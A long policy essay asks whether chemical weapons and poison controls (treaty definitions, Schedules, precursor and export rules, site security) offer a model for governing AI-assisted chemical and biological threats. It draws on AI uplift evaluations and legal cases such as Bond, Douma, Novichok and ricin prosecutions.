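# Poison and toxin controls as a model for governing AI-assisted chemical and biological threats

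## What is being compared, and the argument for comparing it

Poison control is the body of laws, trade rules and medical services through which states let people buy, make and use harmful chemicals while limiting injuries. The older, domestic parts are sales registers, licences for sellers, warning labels and, later, poison centres that advise doctors and parents by telephone. The newer parts are international. The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC), a 1993 treaty in force since 1997, bans chemical weapons and provides for inspections. The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), in force since 1975, bans biological and toxin weapons but has no inspectorate. States have built these controls over about two centuries, around substances that every modern economy needs.

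In 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each put extra safeguards on new models because of possible chemical or biological misuse, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by an international group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Poison control is an attractive model for governing this risk. The chemistry of many poisons has been available in libraries for generations, and states have mostly controlled the substances without restricting the information. If that worked when people learned the chemistry from books, it might also work when they learn it from a chatbot. Whether it would depends on the substances, the kind of AI help and the lesson drawn from poison control.

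### From household chemicals to infectious agents

A poison is a substance that harms the body by its chemical action. Most poisons in ordinary commerce are small molecules, such as pesticides, cleaning products, solvents and medicines taken in excess. The CWC's term "toxic chemical" is about as broad. In the treaty text published by the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which carries out the CWC, it covers any chemical whose action on life processes can kill, temporarily incapacitate or permanently harm people or animals, whatever its origin or method of production. A precursor is a chemical used as an ingredient in making another. A toxin is a poison that a living organism makes, and it remains a toxin in law even when a chemist synthesises it. The OPCW's *What is a Chemical Weapon?* notes that the CWC lists two toxins by name: ricin, from the castor bean, and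 saxitoxin, from cyanobacteria.

The term "chemical weapon" describes a purpose as well as a substance. Under the general purpose criterion, a toxic chemical or precursor is a weapon unless its holder has it for a permitted purpose, in a type and quantity consistent with that purpose.

Chlorine shows why the drafters chose this route. Water companies disinfect with it, manufacturers make plastics from it, and the German army released it against Allied trenches at Ypres in 1915. It does not appear in the Schedules, the CWC's three lists of chemicals subject to declaration and inspection. The OPCW's *To exclude completely the possibility of the use of chemical weapons* cites it as an example of an unlisted chemical of security concern, because it is very widely used in industry and attackers have used it as a weapon in recent years. A cylinder of chlorine at a waterworks is an industrial good,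 but it becomes a chemical weapon in the hands of someone who means to hurt people with it. Goods with both legitimate and harmful uses are called "dual use". No state could ban chlorine, so the law has to depend on what people intend to do with it, and officials have to infer that from what they can see, which is largely type and quantity.

All these substances fit on a single spectrum. The Royal Society's *The Chemical Weapons Convention and convergent trends in science and technology* (2013), the record of a seminar at OPCW headquarters, describes a "biochemical threat spectrum" that runs from classical chemical agents, such as nerve and blister agents, to bacteria and viruses. Toxins are in the middle, next to bioregulators, the chemicals that control functions of the human body. Household and industrial chemicals extend the spectrum at the chemical end.

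Most of the changes along this line are gradual. At the household end, almost everyone already owns the substance; further along, someone must synthesise, extract or grow it. According to the seminar record, sharp distinctions between chemistry and biology break down around toxins and bioregulators, but incubation periods and contagiousness do separate biological weapons from chemical ones. A toxin does not multiply after release, whereas an infectious agent multiplies inside its host, and some infectious agents then spread to other people. Both treaties cover toxins, but Crowley and Dando (2023) argue in *Lost in the Gap* that this overlap hides a regulatory gap.

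### Two kinds of AI help

Lalitha Sundaram, who works on biosecurity at Cambridge, asks people discussing these risks to say first what kind of AI they mean, partly to discourage them from crediting it with "near-magical qualities". Two kinds are relevant to this comparison.

A general assistant, such as ChatGPT or Claude, gathers and explains information scattered across public sources, fits it to the user's situation and helps troubleshoot, in some cases over live audio and video. It mostly reduces what the user has to know beforehand. A specialised tool is a model trained on chemical or biological data that proposes molecules or proteins, predicts their properties or plans a synthesis. It can suggest things that no expert knew, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that such designs often fail when tested. General-purpose agents can now operate specialised tools on a user's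 behalf, which opens those tools to people who could not have run them alone. It remains unclear how far this changes the risk, for novices or for experts.

By early 2026, leading AI models matched or beat experts on many tests of knowledge relevant to biological weapons. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a study in which OpenAI's o3, a 2025 model, outperformed 94% of specialists at troubleshooting virology laboratory protocols. Later models are stronger. Anthropic grades its own models against two thresholds. A model reaches CB-1 if it could meaningfully help a person with basic technical training produce a known chemical or biological weapon, and CB-2 if it could replace the experts whose scarcity limits the development of new weapons of these kinds. In June 2026, Anthropic treated Claude Mythos 5 as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2. It called this judgment much less clear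 than for earlier models, and thought that the model could significantly help well-resourced groups if it had no safeguards. In September, Anthropic reached the same conclusion about Mythos 5.1, with some uncertainty.

The public may not have access to everything a model can do. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the company's November release is one underlying model under two names. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards on biology and cybersecurity, but organisations have to apply for Mythos.

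Specialised tools have also advanced quickly. Sundaram recounts that in March 2025 the US National Academies judged that existing or near-term tools could design biomolecules, including toxins, but could not modify or create pathogens. Within a year, researchers had used a biological model to generate a heavily modified virus, though it infects bacteria, not people.

Nearly all of these examples come from biology. Developers have given chemical risks less attention in their evaluations than biological ones, so measurements of AI are scarcest for chemical threats, where poison control has the most experience.

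Like chlorine, AI help is dual use. ABC News' *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of AI that could have supported biological weapons* (2026) describes, among other cases, a request for Claude's help with a grant application for research that would have given a mosquito-borne virus new properties. Anthropic blocked it, while acknowledging that such work could lead to better vaccines and treatments as well as a more dangerous virus. An inspector who finds far more chlorine than a waterworks needs has evidence about its purpose. Advice has no quantity to compare with its stated use, so whoever screens requests has to judge from the wording and what they know about the person asking.

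### The stages of a threat

Any attempt to harm people with a poison or pathogen goes through the same broad stages, and each familiar control acts on one or two of them.

| Stage | What has to happen | Familiar controls |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | Someone decides to cause harm | Criminal law, policing, professional ethics |
| Knowledge | They learn what to make and how | Few: secrecy around state weapons programmes, some training in responsible conduct |
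| Materials | They obtain ingredients and equipment | Sales registers, licences, precursor rules, export controls |
| Making | They turn the materials into a working substance | Declarations by chemical plants, inspections, laboratory rules |
| Use | The substance reaches its victims | Site security, detection, police work |
| Response | Doctors and officials limit the damage | Poison centres, antidotes, international assistance, prosecution |

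The CWC system covers almost every row. According to the OPCW, member states must make the treaty's prohibitions a crime for individuals, control access to dangerous chemicals, report transfers of scheduled chemicals and accept inspectors. They can also ask for assistance after an attack. The row for knowledge is nearly empty, and knowledge is mostly what a general assistant provides. The refusals and filters that AI companies have built into their models are therefore a fairly new type of control, at a stage that states had largely left uncontrolled.

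Sundaram argues that how much AI can contribute depends on the stage, on who the actor is, and on what that actor can already do and absorb. She expects AI to have an effect at the design stage. Repeated physical testing remains necessary whatever the software suggests, and she calls the move from digital design to the physical world "a significant pinch point".

A little arithmetic makes the policy question clearer. Let *N* be the number of people who form the intent in some period, *k* the share of them who acquire the knowledge, *m* the share of those who then get the materials, *b* the share of those who succeed in making the substance, *u* the share of those who manage to use it, and *H* the average harm of a completed attack after doctors and officials have responded. The expected harm is then

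*N* × *k* × *m* × *b* × *u* × *H*.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI systems raise *k* from 20% to 60%. Expected harm triples if nothing else changes. If a state then cuts *m* from 30% to 10%, expected harm returns to its original level without any restriction on knowledge. This is the simplest form of the reasoning behind poison controls.

This reasoning can go wrong in several ways. The state cannot lower *m* for a substance found in every kitchen. AI may also help at more than one stage: the *International AI Safety Report 2026* mentions guidance on regulatory obstacles as well as technical ones, which would raise *m* along with *k*. The reasoning could also err in the opposite direction, because the extra people whom AI carries past the knowledge stage may be mostly beginners, who fail more often at making things, so *b* would fall as *k* rose. Experts still disagree about whether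 AI mainly helps novices or mainly speeds up people who already have the skills, and the answer determines which of these corrections is larger. Lastly, *H* is an average, which is a poor guide to what a government should prepare for if one attack in ten thousand could kill millions.

### What a comparison class is for

A comparison class is a set of past cases that people treat as similar enough to a new case to learn from. The Institute for Law & AI's *AI is Like…* surveys 55 analogies for AI and describes cases in which the choice of analogy significantly influenced internet policy. Discussions of catastrophic risk most often compare AI to nuclear weapons.

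Poisons differ usefully from the nuclear case because part of the comparison is literal. If someone uses a chatbot's advice to poison a neighbour, that is still a poisoning, and the laws on murder and on the sale of chemicals apply as before. Sundaram points out that both treaties depend on purpose, so AI's involvement doesn't affect whether they apply. The comparison becomes an analogy when it extends from poisons to infectious agents, or from controlling a chemical to controlling an AI model.

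People can want three things from this comparison. The first is institutions, such as licences, registers, inspectorates and treaties, that a government might copy or extend. The second is base rates, meaning how often people attempt this kind of harm, how often they succeed and how many victims there are. The third is expectations. No health ministry expects to eliminate poisonings, and nobody treats a single poisoning as proof that the system has collapsed. Applying the same expectations to AI-assisted threats means treating them as another chronic problem that a competent state keeps within bounds.

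These are separate claims, and each needs its own support. Copying an institution makes sense only if the new danger has the feature that the institution works on. A sales register, for example, requires sales. Base rates carry over only if the conditions that produced them persist, and a technology that changes who can acquire the knowledge may change those conditions. The expected death toll depends more on the size of the worst cases than on their frequency. A government could therefore find that licensing works well for some biological supplies and still be wrong to estimate the death toll from the history of poisoning. Equally, the number of people who want to commit mass murder may stay as low as it has always been even if none of the old institutions fits.

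Research on the nuclear comparison supports keeping these claims apart. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. She concludes that transferring a policy directly requires the two fields to be closely similar, while other uses of the analogy, such as borrowing concepts or collecting warnings, can work even when the fields differ greatly. For example, critics of proposals for an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency object that software is diffuse and changes fast, whereas nuclear material is tangible. Hatz counts finding out that a successful policy will not transfer as a lesson too. She also cites a warning by Zaidi and Dafoe, two of the scholars she reviews, about reasoning from a single historical case. The poison comparison avoids that problem because hospitals and courts have recorded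 a very large number of poisonings. With so many cases, it is more tempting to borrow base rates than in the nuclear comparison, and more important to ask whether the old cases resemble the new ones.

### The argument in five premises

The case for treating AI-assisted chemical and biological threats as poisons rests on five premises.

1. *The law can define the dangerous thing.* A seller, an inspector or a court needs some way of telling the forbidden from the ordinary. The section on how the treaties define a chemical weapon tests this premise, and the section on new molecules and remote laboratories tests it again for substances that no list yet names.

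2. *Making it requires materials that few hands control.* There has to be a choke point, a step that every route to the harm must pass and that few actors control. The section on precursors examines the record for chemicals, and remote laboratories raise the further question of who controls the equipment.

3. *Withholding materials works even when knowledge is free.* This goes beyond the second premise, since a state might control a material tightly and still prevent little harm if people turn to something else. The evidence comes from the everyday management of poisons and from the section on knowledge and skill as barriers.

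4. *The harm of any one failure is limited.* Every control leaks, and a leaky system is tolerable only if each leak does bounded damage. The section on limited harm, contagion and the label "chem-bio" takes this up.

5. *Outsiders can check compliance.* Without some check, a state or a company can promise restraint and do as it likes. The section on inspection, disclosure and the limits of a treaty model tests this one.

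The conclusion is that states can manage AI-assisted threats as they manage poisons, by outlawing the harmful purpose, controlling the materials, inspecting those who handle them, treating the victims, and accepting that they won't prevent every case.

Borrowing the institutions of poison and toxin control depends mainly on four premises: a workable definition, a choke point, the effectiveness of withholding materials, and the ability to check. Borrowing the expectations depends above all on harm being limited. If that premise failed, a state could still have good reason to keep its precursor laws. A choke point might also exist somewhere other than in the materials. If a few companies control the most capable models, controlling access to those models could serve the purpose that controlling access to chemicals has served until now. The section on access to AI models as a controlled good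 considers whether it can.

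## How the treaties define a chemical weapon, and where toxins fall

A government can ban chemical weapons by listing the banned chemicals or by describing the banned conduct. A list is easy to apply, since a customs officer can check a shipping label against it, but it goes out of date when someone makes a new poison, and it works badly for chlorine, which has many legitimate uses. A description lasts longer, but people can dispute whether it fits a given case. The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) contains both. Its description sets the limits of the ban, while its lists determine what companies must declare and where inspectors go.

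### Article II, clause by clause

Article II of the Chemical Weapons Convention defines three kinds of thing as chemical weapons, "together or separately": toxic chemicals and their precursors, munitions and devices specifically designed to cause harm by releasing those chemicals, and equipment specifically designed for direct use with such munitions. Since each counts alone, a government can't escape the ban by storing empty shells and their chemical contents separately.

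The words "specifically designed" narrow the category of munitions and equipment, so an ordinary lorry carrying chemical shells is not itself a chemical weapon. The treaty's definition of a toxic chemical has no such limit and covers most of a pharmacy's stock. It excludes blast and heat because they do not injure by chemical action. It also excludes harm to plants, although the OPCW notes that a herbicide could count as a chemical weapon if someone deliberately used it to harm people or animals.

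"Precursor" is also very broad, since it covers ingredients used at any stage of production. Without an exception, the two terms together would outlaw much of the chemical industry.

The exception is for "purposes not prohibited", which Article II lists in four groups. The largest covers industry, farming, research, medicine and other peaceful uses. Protection against toxic chemicals is also permitted, so an army may test gas masks. Armed forces may use toxic substances for military purposes that do not depend on their toxicity, such as fuelling rockets. The last group is law enforcement, including domestic riot control. The OPCW points out that the treaty does not define a "chemical weapons purpose". The drafters listed what is allowed and prohibited everything else, including uses nobody had thought of in 1993.

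The exception for permitted purposes holds only "as long as the types and quantities are consistent with such purposes". A laboratory that tests gas masks needs only small samples, so a government could not use that work to justify a full storage tank. A police force could not justify keeping even a small amount of nerve agent for crowd control, because it is the wrong type of chemical for that purpose. This clause makes the definition usable because it gives inspectors something to measure.

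A definition this broad also covers acts that few people would call chemical warfare. Carol Anne Bond, a Pennsylvania woman, put irritant chemicals on the car, mailbox and doorknob of a former friend who had had an affair with her husband. The friend suffered a minor burn on her thumb. Federal prosecutors charged Bond under the US statute that implements the CWC and closely follows the wording of Article II. In *Bond v. United States* (2014), the Supreme Court overturned her conviction because it found no clear sign that Congress had meant the statute to cover an ordinary local assault. The case shows that when a weapon is defined by purpose, courts may have to narrow the definition later, in ways people can't always predict.

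### What the Schedules are for

The OPCW's *Annex on Chemicals* contains the three Schedules, along with a statement that they "do not constitute a definition of chemical weapons". A chemical can be a weapon even if no Schedule lists it, and listing alone does not make a chemical unlawful.

States sort chemicals into three Schedules by weighing the danger of each against its ordinary uses. Under the guidelines, Schedule 1 is for chemicals that states have developed or used as weapons, or that closely resemble those, and that have little or no peaceful use. Schedule 2 is for chemicals that pose a significant risk but that industry does not make in large commercial quantities. Schedule 3 is for chemicals that have served or could serve as weapons and that industry may make in bulk. Each Schedule also includes precursors. The duties become lighter from Schedule 1 to Schedule 3.

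| | Schedule 1 | Schedule 2 | Schedule 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example or type | Sarin, ricin, saxitoxin | Chemicals with limited commercial production | Phosgene, an industrial chemical that armies used in the First World War |
| Permitted uses | Research, medical, pharmaceutical and protective only | Any purpose the treaty allows | Any purpose the treaty allows |
| Who declares | Approved production facilities, for the past year and the year ahead | Sites that make, process or consume more than a threshold, which runs from 1 kilogram to 1 tonne depending on the chemical | Sites that make more than 30 tonnes in a year |
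| Inspection | Systematic | Sites above ten times the declaration threshold | Sites that make more than 200 tonnes in a year |

The US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Annex on Implementation and Verification* leaves little room for commerce in Schedule 1 chemicals. No country may hold more than one tonne of them in total. A state may transfer them only to another member state, and the recipient may not pass them on. Both states must normally notify the OPCW 30 days before a transfer, but they may give notice of very small shipments of saxitoxin for medical or diagnostic use at the time of transfer.

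For Schedules 2 and 3, companies do most of the work. The UK government's *Chemical Weapons Convention guidance notes* (2025) explain how a chemical manufacturer reports what it made in the past year and why, where it obtained its listed chemicals, and which British companies it supplied. Failing to return the form on time without a reasonable excuse is a crime, as is knowingly giving false information. The national authority then passes the country's declarations to the OPCW. Some plants that make unlisted organic chemicals are also open to verification, according to *Fundamental Provisions*, a guide from India's national authority for the treaty (NACWC).

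This helps explain why chlorine is not on the lists, even though its history and bulk production appear to fit the guidelines for Schedule 3. States take those guidelines into account, but a chemical that meets them is not listed automatically. So many businesses make and handle chlorine that declarations about it would probably create a lot of paperwork and give inspectors little information. Leaving it off the lists avoids that work and does not make a chlorine attack lawful.

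### The definition in hard cases

In January 2023, OPCW investigators found "reasonable grounds" to believe that the Syrian military had dropped two chlorine cylinders on apartment buildings in Douma in April 2018. The gas killed 43 people (Rozei, 2023, *OPCW Confirms More Syrian Chemical Weapons Use*). The investigators did not need to show that chlorine was on a list. Dropping cylinders on homes had no plausible industrial purpose, so the difficult questions were what had happened and who was responsible. The definition works well in a case like this, but the evidence of purpose came from the attack itself.

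Tear gas is harder to classify because its users often have a permitted purpose. Article II defines a riot control agent as an unlisted chemical that rapidly causes irritation or disabling effects, which disappear soon after exposure ends. Police may use these agents for law enforcement, but no one may use them as a method of warfare. States must also declare which ones they hold.

Type and quantity still matter when police use riot control agents. Crowley and Dando describe security forces using these agents in excessive amounts or in confined spaces, which has seriously injured or killed people. They also report that the OPCW's Scientific Advisory Board, a panel of 25 independent experts, warned in 2023 about new systems for spreading the agents over wide areas, because these systems increasingly resemble military equipment. A government can honestly label such a system "law enforcement"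 even though it would also be useful in war, so outsiders have to look at what the system can do as well as how it is labeled.

The most serious dispute of this kind was over drugs that act on the brain. In October 2002, Russian security forces used an aerosolised form of such a drug to end a siege at a Moscow theatre, where Chechen militants held more than 900 hostages. The drug killed more than 120 of the hostages. Russia maintained that the CWC did not regulate such use in law enforcement.

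Nineteen years later, the treaty's member states decided otherwise, concluding that aerosolised use of these drugs is inconsistent with law enforcement. The OPCW's *Understanding Regarding the Aerosolised Use of Central Nervous System-Acting Chemicals* (2021) starts from the treaty's rule that law enforcement is a permitted purpose only if the types and quantities of chemicals are suited to it. The Scientific Advisory Board had found that these drugs are not riot control agents, since their effects usually go beyond temporary irritation, and that they can have a very low safety margin as aerosols, partly because people respond differently to them. The member states added no drug to a Schedule and left the other permitted uses alone. Anaesthetists can therefore still use fentanyl, which the OPCW (2021) gave as an example of a drug that doctors consider safe under controlled medical conditions,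 even though police cannot release it as an aerosol.

The decision had 52 sponsors and passed by 85 votes to 10, according to a US State Department announcement in Lokmat Times' *Nations vote 85-10 for ban on developing Aerosol nerve agents*. Russia voted against it, and its envoy, Alexander Shulgin, told the state news agency TASS that the decision contradicted the CWC and did not specify which chemicals it covered. He said there were about 10,000 such substances in agriculture, medicine and other fields.

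Shulgin's complaint about the missing list is weak, because the decision restricts one way of using these chemicals and places no new duty on a factory that makes one of the 10,000. His complaint that the decision contradicts the treaty is harder to answer. The member states interpreted an existing phrase by majority vote, and Russia rejects their reading and can keep acting on its own reading. A purpose test lets states respond to new weapons without rewriting the treaty, but they still have to agree on what the purposes mean.

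The lists changed for the first time after the Salisbury poisoning. In March 2018, attackers in the English city of Salisbury poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, with a Novichok, a type of nerve agent that Soviet scientists developed during the Cold War. His daughter and two police officers were also poisoned, and all four survived. That June, Dawn Sturgess was exposed to the nerve agent from a discarded perfume bottle in nearby Amesbury, and she died nine days later. Britain accused Russia, which denied involvement.

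No Novichok was then in any Schedule. Costanzi and Koblentz (2020) explain in *Updating the CWC* that Western governments knew of these agents by the 1990s but kept them out of the treaty negotiations. They did so to protect their intelligence sources, and because publicising a new class of nerve agent might have encouraged others to make it. Any public list of dangerous things has this drawback, since it informs attackers as well as inspectors. A purpose test covers a secret weapon without anyone having to describe it.

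Canada, the Netherlands and the United States proposed new entries for Schedule 1 in October 2018, and Russia made a competing proposal a month later. At first, each side blocked the other's proposal. Russia dropped one part of its proposal after the OPCW's staff found that the chemicals in that part did not meet the criteria. In November 2019 the member states adopted both proposals by consensus, adding Novichok agents and a group of nerve agents called carbamates. The OPCW's *Statement by the Director-General in Response to the Adoption of Two Decisions* (2019) says that the changes would bind every member 180 days after formal notice, without ratification. They took effect on 7 June 2020, about 27 months after the attack on Skripal.

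The ban had applied throughout those 27 months. Costanzi and Koblentz stress that the general purpose criterion already made it illegal to use a Novichok as a weapon. British prosecutors relied on the same principle in September 2018, when they charged two Russian suspects with offences that included using and possessing a Novichok, contrary to the Chemical Weapons Act 1996. Listing gave the states information, because governments now had to declare facilities that make these agents and open them to inspection.

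Modern Diplomacy's *Rethinking Chemical Weapons Governance in the Age of AI* cites the Novichok delay as a warning. It argues that if states need well over a year to list one class of agents, they cannot keep up with software that designs toxic molecules in hours. This is a fair criticism of the lists and of inspections that depend on them, but a much weaker one of the ban, since the article acknowledges that Article I of the CWC would in principle cover any use of AI to develop chemical weapons.

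### Toxins under two treaties

Toxins fall under both treaties largely because states negotiated the BWC before the CWC. In the early 1970s governments could agree to ban biological weapons but not chemical ones, so they included toxins in the BWC. Article I covers toxins "whatever their origin or method of production", unless their types and quantities are justified for preventive, protective or other peaceful purposes. Two decades later, the CWC applied a similar test to all toxic chemicals, including toxins.

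The two treaties provide very different kinds of supervision. Clapham and Hotchkiss (2025), who work on science policy at the OPCW, note in *Preventing spread of chemical weapons in an era of rapid technological change* that the BWC is less than four pages long and has no implementing body. The CWC has 167 pages and is the only disarmament treaty that requires a scientific advisory board. However, much of the CWC's oversight of toxins depends on its Schedules. Ricin and saxitoxin are subject to the strict limits and regular inspections of Schedule 1, but most toxins are in no Schedule, so they seldom come to attention through routine declarations.

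Crowley and Dando warn about this regulatory gap. They quote Julian Perry Robinson, a British scholar of chemical and biological weapons, who thought that officials working on one treaty had used the overlap to leave toxins to the other treaty. He feared the overlap was becoming "a gulf into which things disappear".

Crowley and Dando draw part of their evidence from Syria, which joined the CWC in 2013 after a nerve agent attack on its own people. Syria's first declaration gave too little information about toxins. In 2014, after questions from other member states and an OPCW team, it declared a ricin facility as a chemical weapons production facility. It said it had disposed of all the ricin before the treaty took effect for the country, which left inspectors no stockpile to verify. It also said the ricin had been for medical purposes, but the treaty's definition of a chemical weapons production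 facility excludes small facilities that make such chemicals for permitted uses. The OPCW later verified the facility's destruction, but Crowley and Dando consider the contradiction about its purpose unresolved.

They also describe a 2018 paper in which scientists from India's Defence Research and Development Organisation and related bodies argued that, because the BWC had banned most pathogens, researchers needed to look for new toxic agents in plants for "self-defense purposes". This argument misreads both treaties. The BWC covers toxins as well as pathogens, and "protective purposes" in the CWC means protecting people against toxic chemicals, not defending a country with them.

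The usual reply, that the gap has no legal basis, is correct. Both treaties cover every toxin, listed or not, and a government that made one as a weapon would break both, which answers the Indian paper's claim. But this doesn't settle who would check for violations. Even though ricin was in Schedule 1, the OPCW learned about Syria's ricin facility only after other states had pressed for an explanation. For an unlisted toxin, inspectors would usually have less to start from. The first premise of the poison comparison, that the law can define the dangerous thing, therefore holds for toxins, but compliance is poorly monitored in practice.

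National laws fill some of the gap by controlling possession. In the United States, laboratories must register with the government before they hold any of the pathogens or toxins listed as "select agents", which include ricin and saxitoxin, and the FBI checks the people who will have access to them. The rules exempt toxins below set amounts but have no comparable exemption for small amounts of a live virus or bacterium, because pathogens, unlike toxins, multiply, and someone can grow a large stock of a bacterium from a tiny sample. The CWC's method of judging purpose by quantity therefore suits toxins much better than infectious agents.

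### Ricin in the courts

Ricin has the longest record of criminal use of any toxin. The Manohar Parrikar Institute for Defence Studies and Analyses, an Indian research institute, counts more than 40 ricin plots and incidents worldwide since the late 1970s, none of which caused mass casualties. *From Lab Expertise to Chat Interface* (Alexe, 2026) cites this figure and the institute's explanation that perpetrators generally produced only crude preparations.

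Prosecutors have often treated ricin as a biological weapon. In 2014 an American court sentenced James Everett Dutschke to 25 years in prison for sending letters containing ricin to President Obama and two other officials. After police found ricin in a Cologne man's flat, a German court convicted him in 2020 of making a biological weapon and sentenced him to ten years. In 2023 an American court sentenced Pascale Ferrier to almost 22 years for posting ricin to President Trump and to law enforcement officials in Texas. In January 2025 Axel Rudakubana, who had murdered three girls at a dance class in Southport, England, also pleaded guilty to producing ricin, an offence under Britain's Biological Weapons Act 1974. He received a life sentence with a minimum of 52 years, overwhelmingly for the murders and attempted murders.

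The courts in these cases had little trouble with the definition, even though ricin counts as both a chemical and a biological weapon under international law. Prosecutors could choose which statute to use, and possession without an innocent explanation was strong evidence. This is encouraging for the first premise, although the cases that end in conviction are the ones with good evidence.

In at least one case, a suspect reportedly consulted a chatbot. In November 2025, the Anti-Terrorism Squad in Gujarat, India, announced that it had disrupted a ricin plot involving a doctor from Hyderabad and two accomplices. Investigators alleged that the doctor was taking direction from a handler in the regional branch of Islamic State, and concluded that the doctor had not yet isolated the toxin. Alexe reports that he used ordinary search engines and at least one public chatbot for research. That detail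 comes from an assessment by a private company, Indago Technologies, and does not establish how much the chatbot contributed. The case is evidence that people planning such attacks will try chatbots, but it provides very little evidence about uplift, meaning how much the AI improved his chances compared with public sources alone, because he also used search engines and had not succeeded.

### Judging purpose from a conversation

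Both treaties define weapons by their purpose, so they cover an AI-assisted weapon without amendment. Article I of the CWC also forbids states to assist anyone, "in any way", in activities that the treaty prohibits. Article II doesn't make a general AI assistant a weapon, because the assistant isn't a toxic chemical and nobody designed it specifically for use with chemical munitions. The treaty can cover what someone does with a model's help, but it has no ready-made rule for the company that supplies the model.

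An AI company has to judge purpose with much less evidence than an inspector or a court. A court can hear about purchases, messages and threats, usually after the police have seized something. An AI company sees what the user types, the account's history and perhaps some proof of identity, but not what the user has bought or stored. A stated reason helps only a little, because a false one is easy to give. With an open-weight model, which people can download and run on their own computers, the developer may not see any of the user's activity.

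Most people who ask about poisons have good reasons, which makes it harder to identify the few who intend harm. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company's model receives a million questions about toxic chemicals, ten of them from people who intend harm. A filter that blocked nine of those ten and 1% of the rest would block about 10,000 innocent questions. Only about one blocked question in 1,100 would come from someone who intends harm, so a block would be far too weak as evidence to convict anyone.

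A refusal is a much smaller penalty than prison, so an AI company can reasonably act on weaker evidence than a criminal court can, at least where the possible harm is severe and the innocent user can find help elsewhere. The company can also apply the idea behind "types and quantities" by asking whether the detail in a request fits the reason for it. A nurse needs to recognise and treat the symptoms of a poisoning, and a novelist needs a believable scene, but neither needs working instructions for production, so a request for those is a little like the storage tank at the gas mask laboratory. The test is weakest for professional chemists and biologists, whose legitimate work can require nearly the same detail as a weapon would.

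AI companies can also use lists, if they use them as the CWC does. A list of sensitive subjects can determine which conversations get closer attention, as the Schedules determine which factories get inspectors. If a company treated its list as the definition of danger, it would refuse a student's question about the history of sarin and answer a request for help with an attack using an unlisted chemical. To avoid both mistakes, the company has to consider what the person seems to be trying to do, but its only evidence is the conversation. Chemical sellers see what a customer buys but usually don't know what the customer has been asking an AI.

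## Controls on precursors

States regulate precursors so that people who know how to make a dangerous chemical still can't easily get the ingredients. The second premise of the poison comparison is that this approach will also work against AI-assisted weapons, because making them requires materials that few hands control. Such a material is a choke point, and it has to meet three conditions:

- It is necessary, meaning that every practical route to the harm uses it.
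- Its suppliers are few enough for a government to supervise.
- Sellers or officials can tell legitimate buyers from dangerous ones at a bearable cost.

Few materials fully meet all three conditions. Whether a material is necessary depends on how broadly one defines the harm. A chlorine attack requires chlorine, but an attacker who can't get it may turn to another poison. Chlorine also has too many suppliers to be a choke point. So do castor beans, the source of ricin, because farmers grow them as an ordinary crop. By contrast, Schedule 1 chemicals have so few lawful users that officials can check every one. A government can also create a choke point by requiring buyers to use approved sellers, which leaves officials with fewer sellers to supervise.

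### How the controls work

The CWC's rules on transfers loosen from one Schedule to the next. The limits on Schedule 1 chemicals allow almost no trade. Members may trade Schedule 2 chemicals with one another but, with narrow exceptions, not with countries outside the treaty. They may sell Schedule 3 chemicals to those countries if the exporting government first obtains an end-use certificate from the importing government. In the certificate, the importing government must state the type and quantity of the chemical, the end user and the intended use, and promise that the chemical will be used only for permitted purposes and that the buyer will not pass it on.

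The certificates make a second government answerable for the sale, which is useful against a smuggler but not against a government that wants the weapons itself. Only a handful of countries remain outside the CWC, so the certificates now cover little of the world's chemical trade, which is controlled mainly through national export licences.

The Australia Group, an informal arrangement among 42 countries and the European Union, coordinates those licences. Australia started it in 1985 after Iraq used chemical weapons against Iran, having bought many of the materials through ordinary trade. Members agree on common lists of precursors, equipment, biological agents and toxins, and each member writes the lists into its own export law. A company that wants to export a listed item applies for a licence, and officials look at the buyer, the stated use and the risk that someone will divert the goods.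 A government that refuses a licence tells the other members, which undertake to consult it before approving essentially the same sale, so that the buyer can't simply go to another member.

Members also have catch-all clauses for unlisted items. An exporter needs a licence for such an item if the government warns that the buyer may want it for chemical or biological weapons, and an exporter who already knows of such a purpose must notify the government. Like the general purpose criterion in the ban on weapons, these clauses cover items by their intended use. Unlike a list, they work only when someone has grounds to suspect the buyer.

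Export controls don't apply to domestic sales. The 1988 UN convention against drug trafficking covers both domestic and international sales, and it has given states most of their practical experience with controlling precursors. Article 12 requires them to supervise the companies that make and distribute listed chemicals, to monitor international trade, and to seize shipments when they have enough evidence that the chemicals are meant for illegal drugs. An importing country can ask exporting countries to notify it before a shipment leaves if the chemical is on the more tightly controlled of the convention's two lists. This gives its officials time to check whether the buyer exists and has a plausible need for that amount. The International Narcotics Control Board, which monitors the convention, runs an online system for these notices.

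The European Union's Regulation 2019/1148, which has applied since February 2021, extends such checks to individual shoppers. It covers chemicals used in homemade explosives, many of which also have ordinary uses in homes and gardens. Members of the public may buy the restricted ones above set concentrations only if their country runs a licensing scheme and gives them a licence. Officials consider why the applicant needs the chemical, whether a safer alternative would work, how the applicant will store it, and any criminal record. Businesses and farmers need no licence, but the seller must ask them for proof of identity, the nature of the business and the intended use, and keep the answers for 18 months.

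Sellers and online marketplaces also have to report suspicious transactions to a national contact point within 24 hours. A customer who can't explain the intended use or wants an unusual quantity gives grounds for suspicion. The seller may refuse the sale but has to report the attempt whether or not it does. Reporting matters because a customer turned away by one shop can try another, and only someone who hears from both shops can connect the two attempts.

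### Site security and the lapse of CFATS

Checks on buyers do not prevent theft. From 2007 the United States addressed theft and sabotage through the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards (CFATS). According to *Chemical Security*, a September 2026 report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, facilities reported the listed chemicals they held above set quantities or concentrations. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) then decided which sites were high-risk, and those sites had to write security plans that met 18 standards, on matters such as fences, access and computer security. Inspectors were supposed to visit every two years. By 2023, CISA had designated about 3,200 of some 45,000 chemical facilities as high-risk. This let regulators concentrate on about 7% of sites, the sort of narrowing that a choke point requires.

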